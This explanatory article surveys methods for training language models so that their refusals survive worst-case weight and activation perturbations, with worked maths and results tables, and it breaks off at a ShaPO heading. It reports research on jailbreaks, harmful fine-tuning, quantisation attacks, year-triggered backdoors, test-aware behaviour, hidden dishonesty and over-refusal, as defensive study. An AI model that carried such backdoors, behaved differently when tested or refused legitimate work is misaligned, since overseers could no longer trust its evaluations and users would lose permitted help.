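# Training Language Models Against Worst-Case Weight and Activation Perturbations

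## What is a worst-case perturbation, and why train a model against one?

Methods that train against worst-case perturbations aim to make a neural network's behaviour harder to disrupt. During training, an optimisation procedure searches for the small change to the network or its input that would most damage a desired behaviour. The network then learns to maintain that behaviour with the change in place. Researchers apply these methods to large language models mainly to protect their refusal of harmful requests and, less often, their honesty.

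### What training changes

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and writes a long answer by repeating that step. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every request. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from an input using those weights, so they change with the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, a vector called the residual stream passes through the layers in turn, and each layer reads it and adds its output to it.

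To train a model, developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the output is far from what they want. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right next token. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent shifts all the weights a small step the other way, over and over:

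θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ denotes the weights, L the loss and η the step size. A small step up the gradient raises the loss about as much as any step of that size can, and most searches for damaging perturbations work this way.

Pretraining on a huge body of text gives a model most of its knowledge, and developers add refusals afterwards. In refusal training they pair harmful requests with refusals and raise the probability of the refusal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version with a second term that also pushes the model away from a harmful answer to the same request. Preference training works from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, set out the loss for a popular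 form of it, direct preference optimization:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ], with r(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, r measures how much more likely an answer is under the model being trained than under a frozen reference model π_ref. The constant β sets the scale, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r for the preferred answer increases relative to r for the rejected answer.

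Neither loss depends on how the model behaves at nearby weights. Training can therefore stop at weights where the model refuses reliably, even though some small change to those weights would make it comply.

### Why good behaviour can be fragile

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, on artificial tasks. They found that it rarely altered the model's underlying capabilities. The model typically learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which they called a "wrapper". When a later task made a hidden capability useful again, the model recovered it within a few gradient steps. This suggests that a safety-trained model often still contains whatever produces the harmful answer, and that the training has mostly taught the model not to use it.

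Evidence from artificial tasks would not settle the matter for large models by itself, but results from actual language models point the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, repeats the wrapper account and describes 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on data filtered to remove dangerous material. These models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on biological-threat text. For safeguards added after pretraining, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. This difference is consistent with the wrapper account, since later training has little to uncover if the model never learned the capability.

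Filtering is not a general substitute, though. Casper and colleagues report that it gives durable results when developers remove whole scientific domains, but not for simpler propensities such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Developers have to train dispositions such as refusal and honesty into the model, so they still need a way to make them last.

### The min-max objective

One answer is to change what training minimises. Write δ for a perturbation and r for its radius, the limit on its size. The general objective is

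min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, δ) ]

In the inner part, the adversary looks for the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that keep even that raised loss low. The "adversary" here is usually an optimisation procedure, not a person. When δ changes the weights, the radius is written ρ and a single δ applies to every input in the batch, so the adversary must find the one change that raises the average loss most. When δ changes the activations, the radius is written ε and each input gets its own δ.

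Suppose one setting of the weights has a refusal loss of 0.10, which rises to 2.00 at the worst point within the radius, and another has a loss of 0.15, which rises only to 0.30. Ordinary training favors the first setting, while min-max training favors the second. When the perturbation is to the weights, researchers call the increase in loss (1.90 for the first setting and 0.15 for the second) sharpness.

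Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a model with billions of weights, so in practice "worst-case" means the worst perturbation found in a few gradient steps. A model that withstands that perturbation may still fail against one found by a better search.

Random perturbations are much weaker than worst-case ones. For a small step of fixed length, the steepest direction raises the loss by the step length times the length of the gradient. A random direction typically has an effect smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of weights, which is about 90,000 for a model with 8 billion weights, and is about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. This estimate ignores curvature, which matters for larger steps, but the measurements broadly agree with it.

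Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open models in random directions. Refusals held steady near the original weights and then collapsed almost like a step function, a shape the researchers named the "safety basin". Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, then compared random directions with optimised ones of the same length. For every model and ability they tested, performance stayed flat along random directions but fell sharply along optimised ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a given noise level, but this offers no protection against an adversary who can choose the direction.

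Fine-tuning falls between the extremes. Chen and colleagues found that the landscape along the path from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's own later version was much like the one along random directions. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples made refusals collapse, while scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

It is less clear which directions are dangerous. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defined an "alignment direction" as the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned predecessor. Moving the weights along this direction preserved safety over a long distance, while harmful fine-tuning moved them almost at right angles to it, so they concluded that the directions at right angles should be suppressed. But in a space of billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, including the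 random directions that Peng and colleagues found harmless. The *AsFT* measurements support the claim that direction matters as well as distance, but they do not show that being at right angles makes an update harmful.

Random noise can also do harm if it is large enough. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and measured its attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the harmful answer an attacker wanted. The strongest noise on the weights raised the rate from 11% to 17% according to one automated judge. The strongest noise on the activations raised it to 23% according to the same judge, and from 8% to 63% according to another. The wide gap between the two judges is a reason not to rely on either. The activation noise also nearly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary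 text, so some of the damage was not specific to safety.

Activations are also more sensitive to changes in a chosen direction than to random ones. The 2025 paper *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* compared random changes to activations with changes that followed the gradient towards a harmful reply. The gradient-based changes disrupted refusal more, and the loss rose much more sharply in that direction.

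### Where the adversary acts, and what the danger is

An adversary can change the input, the activations or the weights, and each requires quite different access. Any user can change the input. Changing the activations requires control of the running model, and changing the weights requires control of the model file or of a service that fine-tunes it. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, an October 2026 paper, points out that an attacker has to repeat a malicious prompt, whereas a fault in the weights persists through every later use, including an agent's internal planning steps that no user sees.

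Chen and colleagues note that a model's first operation multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so some changes to that matrix have exactly the same effect as a change to the input. They infer that a model vulnerable to weight perturbations will also be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. This inference is suggestive at best for real prompts, because prompts consist of whole tokens and the equivalent input may not correspond to any text a user could type.

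The threats these methods are meant to counter do not correspond exactly to these places. One is the adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, which gets a harmful answer out of a model that would refuse the plain request. Another is a later change to the weights, whether a malicious actor fine-tunes the model on harmful examples or an ordinary customer adapts it to a new task and accidentally weakens its refusals. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defender can realistically aim only to make undoing it laborious.

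The remaining danger is bad behaviour that normal testing does not trigger. A backdoor is the clearest case, because the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so testers who do not know the trigger will not see it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model was trained to act harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training could even strengthen that backdoor. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, makes the more general point that safety fine-tuning can only mitigate undesirable capabilities that somebody already knows about.

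A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the AI company Anthropic for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema fairly objects that the figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

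Perturbing activations is relevant to the first and last of these dangers even if no attacker ever modifies an activation. Latent adversarial training trains a model under such perturbations in the hope that they can stand in for prompts and triggers that nobody has thought of.

### Testing with a perturbation and training against one

The same perturbation can be used to test a model or to train it, and it is easy to confuse results about the two. A tester perturbs a finished model to see what breaks, which doesn't improve the model. In training, the developer perturbs the model temporarily, computes a correction under the perturbation, applies that correction to the original weights, and then releases the model unperturbed. Casper and colleagues list testing and training as separate research problems. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had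 reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Testing models under perturbation is worthwhile whether or not training against it works. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that questioning a model, however extensively, cannot certify how it will behave after its weights change. Models with different weights can answer every question identically and still respond differently to the same gradient step. They also produced language models with this problem, including a version of Llama-3.2-3B that gave safe responses to 95% of a standard set of harmful requests, but to only 9% after a single update on harmless data. The ordinary version stayed at 97%. They induced this fragility deliberately and do not claim that it commonly arises in standard training, so the experiment shows that a model can pass safety tests and still have this flaw,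 but not how often that happens.

A model trained against one search procedure at one radius should do well against that procedure at that radius. It therefore needs to be tested against something it wasn't trained on, such as a stronger search or actual fine-tuning.

### Measuring refusal, over-refusal and honesty

Refusal needs at least two numbers. On harmful requests, testers count the attack success rate. On harmless ones they count over-refusal, for which *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) gives the obvious formula:

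over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests asked

Either number misleads alone, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. A model can also seem helpful to legitimate users only because it refuses almost nothing. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 benchmark of biological research prompts, first gave 19 models 15 requests that any well-aligned model should decline. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused at most 1.3% of the time, so their willingness to answer a legitimate biologist is not evidence of good judgement.

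A model also has to keep refusing as the conversation continues. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools over many steps, measures how often a model complies after first refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 later complied in 8% of the cases it first refused, and Mistral Large 3 in 60%.

Honesty means not asserting what the model internally represents as false, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by first eliciting what a model believes and then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. In early 2025, it found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Scores have changed since then. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives honesty rates of 89% to 95% on this test for three Claude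 models.

Robustness in one of these properties need not carry over to another, because the min-max objective protects only what its loss measures. Training that lowers the worst-case refusal loss puts no direct limit on how a perturbation affects honesty, and if every training example is a harmful request, the easiest way to lower the loss may be to refuse more of everything. One property can improve while another worsens even without perturbations. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, its model Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

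Bakman and colleagues found that a perturbation can affect safety and honesty differently. One update on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, cut the safe responses of their fragile Llama models from 95% to 22%. For honesty, training had hidden dishonest behaviour that an update was meant to release, but the same kind of update only lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 55% to 53%. In Mistral-7B, both properties collapsed. Trivia accuracy is a rough proxy for lying, but the two Llama results differ too much for one score to stand in for the other.

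## How does training against worst-case weight changes work?

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), both from 2020, turned the min-max objective for weights into a practical training step. Both were designed to help image classifiers generalise, which means doing nearly as well on new data as on the training data. Later work applied the same update rule to refusal training, though neither method was originally meant to protect safeguards from tampering.

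### The SAM step

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, began with the min-max objective and a limit ρ on the length of the weight perturbation δ. To make the inner search tractable, they replaced the loss near the current weights with a straight-line approximation:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ, where g = ∇L(θ)

The first term does not depend on δ, so the adversary only has to make g·δ as large as possible. Among vectors no longer than ρ, the best choice points the same way as g and uses the whole allowance:

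δ̂ = ρ g / ‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖ removes the gradient's own length, so the perturbation has length ρ whether the slope is steep or gentle. The trainer then computes a fresh gradient at the perturbed weights θ + δ̂, restores the original weights, and uses the fresh gradient to update them:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + δ̂)

Restoring the weights matters because otherwise every update would include δ̂, which increases the loss. Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

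This update omits the term in the exact gradient of the perturbed loss that accounts for how the perturbation δ̂ shifts as the weights θ change. Foret and colleagues dropped that term to save computation, then tested the effect by training a small image classifier with and without it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. Algebraically, the dropped term is roughly proportional to ρ²/‖g‖, so it is small while the gradient is large and grows as the gradient shrinks, which may explain this pattern. Surprisingly, the model trained without the term had the lower test error, which the researchers could not explain.

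They also tried a stronger adversary that took several gradient steps instead of one. Five steps made no difference to test error on CIFAR-10 (2.77% either way) and very little on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes (16.60% with five steps, 16.72% with one). But five steps did find more damaging weight changes. On CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness at the end of training was 2.26 with five steps and 0.17 with one. So one step is enough to improve test accuracy, but it may not be enough for a safeguard.

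### What the perturbed loss penalises

The straight-line approximation is good enough for choosing δ̂, but it hides part of what SAM does to the model. Keeping one more term of the expansion gives

L(θ + δ̂) ≈ L(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² uᵀHu

Here u = g/‖g‖ is the uphill direction, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The curvature along u, uᵀHu, measures how quickly the slope steepens in that direction. Lowering the perturbed loss therefore means lowering some combination of the ordinary loss, the size of the gradient and this curvature.

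The relative importance of the gradient and the curvature depends on where the weights are. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) worked out the worst-case rise in loss for a small radius ρ in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Away from a minimum, the gradient term dominates, and the rise is about ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, and the rise is about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction.

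SAM's update depends on curvature even though SAM never computes the Hessian H. For small ρ, the gradient at the perturbed point is approximately g + ρHu, and ρHu is the gradient of ρ‖g‖. A SAM update is therefore close to a gradient descent step on the loss plus ρ‖g‖, which penalizes steep slopes.

A made-up example with a single weight shows how the penalty can change which minimum is best. One minimum is sharp, with loss 0 and curvature 10. The other is flat, with loss 0.1 and curvature 1. At a radius of 0.2 the worst-case losses are

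sharp: 0 + ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.20

flat: 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.12

Ordinary training favours the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. SAM's objective favours the flat minimum only when the radius is above about 0.15, where the two worst-case losses are equal. At smaller radii, the sharp minimum has both the lower ordinary loss and the lower worst-case loss.

In the same example, suppose the weight sits 0.01 to the right of the bottom of the sharp valley and the step size is 0.05. Ordinary gradient descent moves it halfway to the bottom. SAM instead uses the gradient at 0.21, which is 2.1, and moves the weight to 0.095 to the left of the bottom. In the flat valley, the gradient at 0.21 is only 0.21, so the same procedure puts the weight almost exactly at the bottom. SAM can therefore settle in a flat valley but keeps overshooting in a sharp one. In a real network, this repeated overshooting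 can move the weights out of a narrow valley, although a flatter one may not be within reach.

SAM worked well on the image classifiers of its day. Foret and colleagues used it to cut a large classifier's error on ImageNet, a much bigger set of photographs, from 20.3% to 18.4%. The improvement was much larger when they randomised some of the training labels in CIFAR-10. With 80% of the labels randomised, ordinary training reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images and SAM reached 77.9%. They also measured curvature directly, and in one network the largest curvature at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

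### Perturbing the inputs and the weights together

AWP was developed in response to a problem with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label images correctly after an adversary has slightly altered their pixels. Classifiers trained this way do much better on altered training images than on altered test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. By the end it correctly labelled 84% of the altered training images but only 43% of the altered test images. They reported an equivalent gap of under 10 percentage points for ordinary training on unaltered images.

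They noticed that the gap widened at the same point in training as the loss became sharper in weight space. Their remedy was to perturb the weights as well as the images. Each update has four steps:

1. The adversary alters every image in the batch separately, taking ten small gradient steps to raise that image's loss while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit.
2. With the altered images in place, the adversary computes the gradient of the average loss over the whole batch and shifts the weights uphill. The shift δₗ in each layer l must satisfy ‖δₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖, where θₗ denotes that layer's weights and γ is a small fraction, typically between 0.1% and 1%.
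3. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss with both perturbations in place, and takes a descent step.
4. The trainer subtracts δ, so that the next update starts from the unperturbed position plus the descent step.

Steps 3 and 4 together compute θ ← (θ + δ) − η∇L(θ + δ) − δ. The two δ terms outside the gradient cancel, which leaves the SAM update. AWP is therefore SAM applied to the loss on adversarial images, with a different rule for the size of the perturbation. As with SAM, one gradient step was enough to find the weight perturbation, since five or ten steps gave almost the same robustness.

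#### Why one weight perturbation serves the whole batch

Altering one image has no effect on the loss of any other, so the adversary can maximise each image's loss independently. A weight perturbation affects every image, so if two images have weight gradients that point in opposite directions, no small perturbation can raise the loss on both. Wu and colleagues call the image perturbation a local worst case and the weight perturbation a global one, and argue that the two complement each other.

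When training on several processors, Foret and colleagues let each one compute a separate weight perturbation for its share of the batch. Smaller shares tended to produce models that generalised better. This may be partly because a perturbation shared by fewer examples can raise the loss on each of them more, but Foret and colleagues left the question for future work.

#### Why an absolute radius misleads

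A perturbation of length 0.1 is a 1% change to a layer whose weights have length 10, but a 20% change to one whose weights have length 0.5. A single absolute limit on perturbation length can therefore allow only negligible changes to one layer and ruinous changes to another.

SAM's single radius ρ for the whole network also has a deeper problem, because perturbations of the same size can have very different effects on networks that compute the same function. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Suppose a tiny network has one weight in each of two layers, both equal to 1. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 10%. If the weights are rescaled to 10 and 0.1, the network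 computes the same function, but adding 0.1 to the second weight doubles the output. AWP's relative limit avoids this problem because the permitted perturbation scales with the size of each layer's weights.

#### What AWP achieved

The table gives results from Wu and colleagues on three image datasets. The third, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarially altered test images that the network labels correctly. The best checkpoint is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy.

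| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Accuracy on unaltered images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 52.8% | 44.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial + AWP | 55.4% | 54.7% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 27.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial + AWP | 30.7% | 30.3% | 54.2% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 53.4% | 44.5% | 92.2% |
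| SVHN | Adversarial + AWP | 59.1% | 55.9% | 93.9% |

Most of the gain comes from preventing the decline late in training. On CIFAR-10, AWP adds 10.3 points of robust accuracy at the end of training but only 2.6 at the best checkpoint, and a developer could avoid much of the decline by stopping early. The remaining improvement held up against a stronger ensemble of four attacks, where adding AWP to five existing training methods raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points. On both CIFAR datasets, accuracy on unaltered images fell by two to four points at the best checkpoint.

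### Does flatness explain the gains?

Both groups offered a theoretical reason to expect flat minima to generalise, drawn from PAC-Bayes theory, a family of theorems that bound a model's loss on new data. In the version from Foret and colleagues, the following holds with high probability:

loss on new data ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of training loss at θ + δ, plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ²

The proof starts from a result about the average loss when random noise perturbs the weights. The maximum loss within a radius is at least as large as the average loss over noise that stays within that radius, so the proof can replace the average with the maximum. It also assumes that random noise does not, on average, lower the loss on new data. The researchers expected this to be true of a fully trained network but not of every setting of the weights.

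This is weak support for SAM. The bound is informative only if its right-hand side is below 1, the highest possible error rate, and the last term alone exceeds 1 unless the weights are tiny. For a network with 10 million weights, 50,000 training images and a radius of 0.05, by the formula in the proof, that term stays below 1 only if the weight vector is shorter than about 0.007, which would make a typical weight around two millionths.

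The other difficulty is that the theorem concerns random noise, not worst-case changes. If it explained the gains, training with random noise should produce much of the benefit. Foret and colleagues found that random perturbations of a fixed length did worse than adversarial ones. Wu and colleagues found that random perturbations flattened the loss only when they were at least 60% as large as the weights. At that size, they made the network hard to train and reduced its robustness. AWP flattened the loss with perturbations 0.5% as large as the weights. The PAC-Bayes argument may have been a good reason to try these methods, but it does not explain why they work.

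#### The rescaling objection

The rescaling trick also shows that flatness, measured as raw curvature, cannot by itself determine how well a network generalises. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that, for a simple ReLU network, rescaling two layers can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing any output. For example, multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 raises the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights a hundredfold, but the network generalises exactly as well as before.

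The objection applies to transformers as well as ReLU networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues list several rescalings that leave a transformer's outputs unchanged or nearly so, including one between two of the matrices that compute attention, the operation that combines information from different token positions. A standard fix, adaptive sharpness, scales the permitted change to each weight by that weight's size, so that rescaling doesn't affect the measurement.

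That answers the mathematical objection, but adaptive sharpness predicted generalisation poorly. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured it in 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and found a correlation with test error that was near zero or negative. Among 72 versions of another image model, the flatter ones did worse on unusual images such as sketches. They also measured 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies' errors on one set of unfamiliar sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness predicted almost none of the variation. Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, which helps generalisation in some settings and hurts it in others.

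#### The flattest model was not the most robust

Wu and colleagues found that a flatter loss did not always come with higher test robustness. Of the adversarial training methods they compared, stopping early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between training and test robustness. It did not give the highest test robustness, because the network had reached only about 60% robustness on its training images when training stopped. Within AWP, raising γ to 2% also gave the flattest loss of all the settings they tried, but it lowered robustness on both training and test images.

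The min-max objective favours weights where the loss is both low and flat, but if the radius is too large, training can raise the loss at the unperturbed weights to make the region around them flatter.

#### The dispute since 2025

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with and without SAM and two other common aids to generalisation. The models trained with these aids often ended up in sharper minima than those trained without them, but generalised better and gave more reliable confidence estimates. The researchers conclude that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned, and that SAM's benefits need not come from flatness.

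Foret and colleagues measured sharpness differently, so the drop in curvature they found, from 24 to 1.0, does not necessarily contradict this result. Their 2020 figures are for raw curvature, which can change when the weights are rescaled. Mason-Williams and colleagues used two measures designed not to change under rescaling, and a third that averages the change in loss at a distance of 0.005ρ from the trained weights. That distance is 200 times smaller than the perturbations SAM uses, so a model could look sharp by the third measure and still be flat at the distance where SAM trained it.

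The distance from the weights at which sharpness is measured matters a great deal. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, asked whether sharpness predicts generalisation when combined with a measure of the network's complexity, such as the length of its weight vector. They took pairs of trained networks in which one was both flatter and simpler, and counted how often that network had the larger gap between training and test loss. In one setting, sharpness measured immediately around the weights made the wrong prediction for 49.5% of pairs, about the same as chance. When they measured it with noise half the size of each weight, the error rate fell to 3.4%. The distance mattered far more than whether they used average or maximum curvature.

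In nearly every setting Cheng and colleagues tried, some combination of sharpness and complexity worked well. The exception was one type of network trained without a common normalisation step, where even combinations that did well elsewhere were wrong for about 31% of pairs. They also note that SAM can be a useful training method even if sharpness doesn't reliably explain why some networks generalise and others do not. Similarly, weight decay, which penalises large weights, often improves test performance, although the length of the weight vector doesn't reliably predict generalisation.

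The dispute over whether flat minima generalise matters for whether a safety-trained model will refuse harmful requests unlike those it saw in training. It matters less for whether the model will still refuse after someone changes its weights, which depends on the loss at the distance and in the directions of that change. A low worst-case loss within the radius helps with this even if flatness explains nothing about test accuracy. But evidence from Cheng and colleagues suggests that flatness very close to the weights may reveal little about the loss farther out.

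### When the weight adversary is too strong

In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether a small network that recognises handwritten digits withstands changes to its weights. Improvements in test error and in robustness to altered images do not show this. Their attack took up to 200 gradient steps and could change every weight by up to a fixed amount.

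They first tried the obvious defence of running this kind of attack during training and minimising the resulting loss, but it failed. Even when the test attack could move each weight by only 0.001, the network's accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits, while a network with no defence scored 70.3%.

Tsai and colleagues point out that training against weight perturbations is harder than training against input perturbations because the adversary and the trainer both change the same parameters. SAM and AWP train successfully despite this difficulty, so it cannot fully explain the failure here. The size of the perturbation is a more likely cause. In training, the adversary could move each of roughly 110,000 weights by 0.01, which allows a total change with a Euclidean length of about 3.3, while SAM's usual radius is 0.05. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but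 an attack of that size also cut the undefended network's accuracy to 9.7%. When the perturbation always reduces the network to guessing, the gradient provides little useful information for training.

Their own method replaced the inner search with a penalty in the loss. The penalty was an upper limit on how far a weight perturbation could shift the gap between the network's scores for the right digit and a wrong one, which they derived by following the error from layer to layer. They also penalised large weights. The resulting network had 80.3% accuracy when the attack could change each weight by up to 0.001, and 39.8% when it could change each by up to 0.01.

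On the harder images of CIFAR-10, training with the penalty made networks more robust to weight changes but less accurate when there was no attack. The 0.001 attack cut an undefended network's accuracy from 58.7% to 13.1%. Networks trained with the penalty were 30% to 39% accurate under the same attack and 38% to 51% accurate without it.

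## Does a flatter alignment loss make refusal more robust?

Researchers who flatten the alignment loss often measure how well a model refuses unfamiliar harmful requests, then argue that its refusals would also survive changes to its weights. It therefore matters whether each experiment tested the model with changed requests or changed weights.

### How quantisation and noise affect refusal

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. This rounds every weight slightly, so people often disturb a safety-trained model this way, usually without harmful intent. Liu and colleagues also quantised Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they used in the noise experiments described earlier. The table gives the model's attack success rate according to three judges, the last of which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

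| Change to the model | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 8.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% | 13.9 |
| Weight noise, weakest | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% | 10.4 |
| Weight noise, strongest | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% | 20.8 |
| Activation noise, weakest | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 9.6 |
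| Activation noise, strongest | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% | 22.3 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the attack success rate but raised perplexity by only 9%. The weakest weight noise damaged general ability more, raising perplexity by 26%, but weakened refusal less. In this model, quantisation seems to weaken refusal more than random noise does for the same loss of general ability.

That pattern does not always hold. When Liu and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits, the HarmBench classifier's rate fell slightly, from 29.7% to 27.7%. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the same inconsistency in earlier research, noting that compression can either weaken a model's tendency to refuse or accidentally strengthen it. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls earlier results inconclusive for models quantised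 after training, but says that training a model with quantisation in the loop has tended to weaken its safety.

Some of the confusion comes from disagreement between the judges. Qwen2 stopped working when both its weights and activations were quantized to 4 bits, and its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232. The attack success rate was 0% according to the HarmBench classifier, 72% according to Llama Guard and 100% according to the refusal-phrase check. That last check counted gibberish as a successful attack because it contained no refusal, even though it would not help an attacker.

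An attacker can also aim for failures that appear only after quantisation. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B complied with harmful requests 8.2 percentage points more often than the 16-bit version, as scored by a language-model judge. An optimised adversarial string widened that gap to 13.6 points on requests not used in the optimisation. Scoring by refusal phrases alone put the widened gap at 35.5 points.

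### Refinement with random perturbations

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this fragility with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient without computing one. It picks a random direction v, measures the loss a short distance β along it on either side of the current weights, and uses the difference:

g = v × [ L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv) ] / 2β

The average of g over many random directions is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean of L over random perturbations of the weights. The method therefore lowers the average loss near the current weights, whereas SAM lowers an estimate of the worst loss nearby. Liu and colleagues proved that one small enough step reduces the expected gap between the smoothed loss and the ordinary loss. Their proof assumes that the ordinary gradient is exactly zero at the start, which is unlikely after the 100 training steps they used.

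Llama-3-8B-Instruct first received 100 ordinary steps of extra safety training and then 10 zeroth-order refinement steps. The ordinary training produced most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights, it cut the attack success rate measured by the HarmBench classifier from 21.0% to 9.0%, and the refinement cut it further to 6.7%. The reported rates imply a test set of about 300 requests, so about seven fewer attacks succeeded after the refinement. The refinement improved results by roughly one to three points under activation noise, but it brought no improvement according to any judge under the strongest weight noise in the table, which is odd for a method that works by averaging over random weight noise.

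Liu and colleagues also tested a version that refined only the layers where adding noise or quantising, one layer at a time, raised the loss most. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, this version lowered Llama Guard's rate from 25.0% to 17.7%, while refining the whole model lowered it to 19.7%. With only the weights at 4 bits, the selective version did worse than refining the whole model.

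As a control, the researchers compared ten zeroth-order steps with ten more ordinary steps. The zeroth-order steps gave a lower average attack success rate, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. But the refinement barely changed the model. Without any perturbation, the attack success rate under each of the three judges was the same before and after refinement, and perplexity changed by 0.0002. Even a tiny shift can push some weights across a rounding threshold, so part of the improvement under quantisation could be luck. Repeating the refinement with different random directions would show how much of it is.

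### ShaPO: perturbing only the safety-related weights

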